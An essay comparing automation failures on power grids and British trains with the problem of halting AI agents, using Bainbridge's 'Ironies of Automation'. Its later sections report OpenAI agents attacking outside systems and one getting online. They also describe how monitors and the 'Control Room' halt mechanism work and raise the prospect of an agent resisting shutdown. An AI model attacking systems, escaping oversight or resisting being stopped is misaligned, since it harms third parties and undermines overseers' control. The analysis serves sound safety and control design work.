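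Knowledge also fades, because people find it hard to recall what they seldom use. They learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have this experience. Programmers who now supervise AI agents after years of writing code themselves may be in a similar position to those first supervisors.

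Taking over also depends on knowing the present state of the system. A person in continuous control already has predictions and half-made decisions about what the process will do next. Someone who suddenly takes over has neither and must act on very little information. In 2011, WECC's operators wrongly expected the Arizona line to return to service within minutes.

Watching a display does not give operators the understanding they lack, because their attention lapses. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge says that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. An automatic alarm therefore has to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarm has failed. IID's control-room software had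 no such alarm in 2011.

Owners install a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and has a poor basis even for that if human judgement was inadequate for the task.

Bainbridge concludes that automation leaves people with a job that only someone in continuous control could do. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice.

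The grid cases contain good examples of missing alarms and of operators with a wrong picture of the grid, but much less evidence of faded skill. Sharper manual skills might not have changed the outcome in San Diego, where operators had no warning, or in Spain, where they had too little time. The argument also doesn't apply equally to all operators. Bainbridge accepts that frequent alarms keep people in practice, and grid operators switch lines and adjust flows as part of their normal work. But they seldom get to handle states such as a grid split in two.

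One objection is that this kind of analysis treats people mainly as a weak component. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that engineers tend to see variation in human performance as a liability that training, procedures and automation should control, although few of those measures would work without that variation. The AWS engineers, for example, had no established procedure for the backlog of leases and had to devise a solution. Bainbridge would probably agree with much of this. The 1983 paper calls it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence, and describes people as impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time.

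The argument also doesn't imply that less automation is always better. Bainbridge cites experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another Ephrath study, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

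### Trains that drivers could not restart

The disturbance that upset Little Barford also stranded trains around London, because an upgrade had removed the drivers' means of restarting them.

Lightning struck a transmission line at 4:52 p.m., and two large power stations and many small generators lost output. Frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, at which point load shedding disconnected 931 MW of demand from about 1.15 million customers, according to Bialek (2019). ESO, the system operator, had the grid secure again within five minutes, and customers had power back within 45 minutes, according to the British government's interim report, *GB Power System* (2019).

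The main account of how trains responded to the frequency dip is *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020), by the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator. Most trains kept running. The exceptions were two new models, Class 700 and Class 717, which Siemens had built and Govia Thameslink Railway (GTR) operated. Within 200 milliseconds of the frequency falling below 49 Hz, protection software on these trains disconnected their motors and locked them out. The overhead lines still had power, but the trains could not use it. They switched to batteries, with reduced lighting and no air conditioning.

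GTR was partway through a software upgrade, so otherwise identical trains responded differently:

| | Version 3.25 and earlier | Version 3.27 and later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of lock-out | Temporary | Permanent |
| Who could clear it | The driver, in about ten minutes | A technician with a laptop, on the train |
| Trains, by the regulator's count | 7 | 22 |
| Trains, by GTR's count | 27 or 28 | About 30 |

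The train counts conflict, even within the regulator's report, which elsewhere gives 30 permanently locked trains. Bialek's figures of about 60 trains, half of them restarted by drivers, agree with GTR's.

GTR had 17 technicians available for about 30 trains, some of them hard to reach, and called in 24 more within the next hour. Staff evacuated passengers from 23 trains according to GTR, though the regulator gives both 23 and 30. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, counted 371 cancelled trains on the affected routes that day. Full service took up to 24 hours to return.

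The old software let a driver clear almost any lock-out by resetting the train's batteries, without knowing what had caused it. If the cause was a damaged component, the reset could restore power to it and start a fire or electrocute someone. Siemens therefore made the lock-out permanent for a list of dangerous conditions, so that a technician had to find the cause before it could be cleared.

Low supply frequency should not have been on the list of conditions that trigger a lock-out, because it is a problem with the grid and nothing on the train needs repair. The regulator understood that the lock-out was there to keep the train's power electronics from interfering with signals, which is a danger only while the frequency is wrong. An automatic restart would have been safe as soon as the frequency recovered. Siemens told the regulator that the original design did restart automatically above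 49.5 Hz.

The threshold was questionable too. The European standard allows supply frequency to fall to 47 Hz, but Siemens had used an advisory note in it that lets trains disconnect below 49 Hz. GTR pointed out that, under Siemens's own specification, the trains should have operated down to 48.5 Hz for short periods.

Siemens had also considered each train separately. The regulator observed that most faults that cause a permanent lock-out affect a single train, whereas low frequency affects every train at once. Waiting for a technician is tolerable when one train fails, but GTR did not have enough technicians for 30. The disruption would have been worse if the upgrade had been finished, because drivers could not have restarted any of the trains.

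Siemens agreed that a brief dip should not have caused a permanent lock-out and developed a patch to let the trains restart themselves. GTR and Siemens decided not to go back to the old version in the meantime because they feared that doing so would put too many trains out of use.

### Stopping an AI agent

In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and elsewhere, TechSpot reported. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

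The company also announced new monitoring. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automatic tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, and if they can't, they must pause the training run or test. This is a sensible default because an undecided team has to stop the work, whereas the operators in 2011 did not intervene while they waited for more information.

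A month later, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported a much longer interval. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 30-minute limits, because those start only when a monitor detects something.

In November 2026 OpenAI described a faster way to carry out the decision. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks every research job that runs a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), gives the steps:

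1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or orders a pause itself.
2. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room.
3. When the job next requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of earlier permissions. OpenAI is working to shorten it and aims for an immediate stop.

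The 35 seconds cover only the last part of an intervention:

T = t_detect + t_judge + t_halt

where

- T is the time from the start of the harmful activity to the stop;
- t_detect is the time until someone or something raises an alert;
- t_judge is the time taken to decide;
- t_halt is the time between the decision and the stop.

If an alert and a judgement each took the full 30 minutes allowed in August, the 35-second halt would account for about 1% of the total, so eliminating it would save little time. If the monitor orders the halt itself, the judgement time (t_judge) almost disappears, and the halt becomes a much larger share of the total.

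Whether a 35-second halt is fast enough depends on what the agent is doing. An agent that takes one action every two seconds can take 17 more after the decision to stop it, and a thousand copies can take 17,000. The halt prevents nearly all of the remaining harm if the agent is working through a task that lasts hours, but it comes too late if one of those 17 actions deletes the only copy of a database. The Iberian grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large group of plants tripped, so a 35-second halt would have been too slow there even if the decision had been instant.

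Approving actions one at a time avoids the delay, but the person checking them soon becomes a bottleneck. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each check takes 20 seconds, the checks take about five and a half hours. Checking only the riskiest 5% takes about 17 minutes. OpenAI also notes that controls on single actions do not suit agents that work alone for hours, days or weeks. A series of steps can add up to something the user did not want, even if each step looks acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* therefore combines blocking with monitoring and with sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the damage an agent can do outside them.

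Staff who read an agent's written reasoning can learn more about its decisions than Bainbridge's operators, who could not follow a computer's decisions at all. But research by Anthropic and others has found that such reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals, according to Fortune.

### What a halted task leaves behind

Refusing a model's requests keeps an agent from choosing further actions. It does not undo earlier ones, and a program the agent has already started may run to its end. Galtea's *Cancel a job*, the documentation of one commercial product, states that a cancelled job stops at its next checkpoint and that the software does not roll back what the job has already created.

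Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records from one database to another, copying each record and then deleting the original. If someone halts it after 400, the new database holds 400 records and the old one holds 600, so anyone who uses only one of them will get wrong answers. If the agent instead deletes each original before writing the copy, a halt between those two steps also loses a record.

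People leave unfinished work in a dangerous state too, as the Arizona technician did in 2011 when he lost his place and skipped a step. Bainbridge mentions displays designed to help operators interrupted partway through a sequence. The equivalent for an agent is a log of each completed step that its replacement can read.

Control Room also has a resting state. If the system fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. Nobody can overlook such a failure, which meets Bainbridge's requirement that automatic systems "should fail obviously". However, one fault can stop every frontier research job at the company. For research, that mostly means lost time, but the same arrangement could be dangerous for agents that operate equipment. Similarly, the British trains each stopped safely but together blocked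 the railway.

The comparison with the grid has a general limit here, because a relay does not resist being switched off and developers cannot assume the same of an AI agent.

### Design rules and the cases that test them

Operators should be able to see whether a safeguard can act now. A light showing that the 2017 scheme was armed would have been correct but useless, so the display has to show whether the scheme can still respond to each loss. For an AI halting system, staff could regularly send a stop order to a harmless job and time the result, which checks the whole chain from the order to the refusal.

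When people block a safeguard on purpose, everyone who relies on it should know. This rule would have helped in Wyoming in 2025, when the two reliability coordinators did not realise that the utility had disarmed a scheme. In Chile it would have made possible the safer repair, which involved blocking the protection first and informing the coordinator. It would not have helped in 2017, when nobody had knowingly blocked anything, so it cannot replace a display of what the safeguard can do.

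Designers should also choose a safe state for a system to rest in after it stops. The trains suggest that designers must also consider what happens if every copy of the system enters that state at once, and that the system should leave it automatically once an external cause has passed. Some systems have no safe state of rest, such as Bainbridge's example of an aircraft in flight, which someone or something must keep stable. An agent's task is usually easier to make safe, because its developer can divide the work into small steps that each leave the data usable.

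The evidence from the cases is more mixed for rehearsal. Drivers of the British trains failed in their first attempts to restart them, and succeeded only after GTR's control centre diagnosed the problem and told them by radio to reset the batteries. Practice might have saved them some minutes. Skill would not have helped on the upgraded trains, although an exercise that simulated low frequency on one of them would have revealed this before August 9. Bainbridge warns that a simulator cannot reproduce faults nobody knows about, and recommends teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses. For AI agents, a useful exercise would be to halt a real task halfway and have a person finish it from the log.

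When a response is needed within seconds, designers should not rely on people to provide it. Spain's hand-switched reactors are the clearest evidence for this. But an automatic scheme can also act wrongly, as the S Line scheme did, and no operator could have caught its error in the three seconds before it tripped the generators. People could have prevented it only in the months before, by reviewing the design or switching the scheme off. Similarly, if an agent can do irreversible damage faster than anyone can halt it, its developers have to decide beforehand which actions it may take alone, how many it may take per minute, and which ones must wait for a person.
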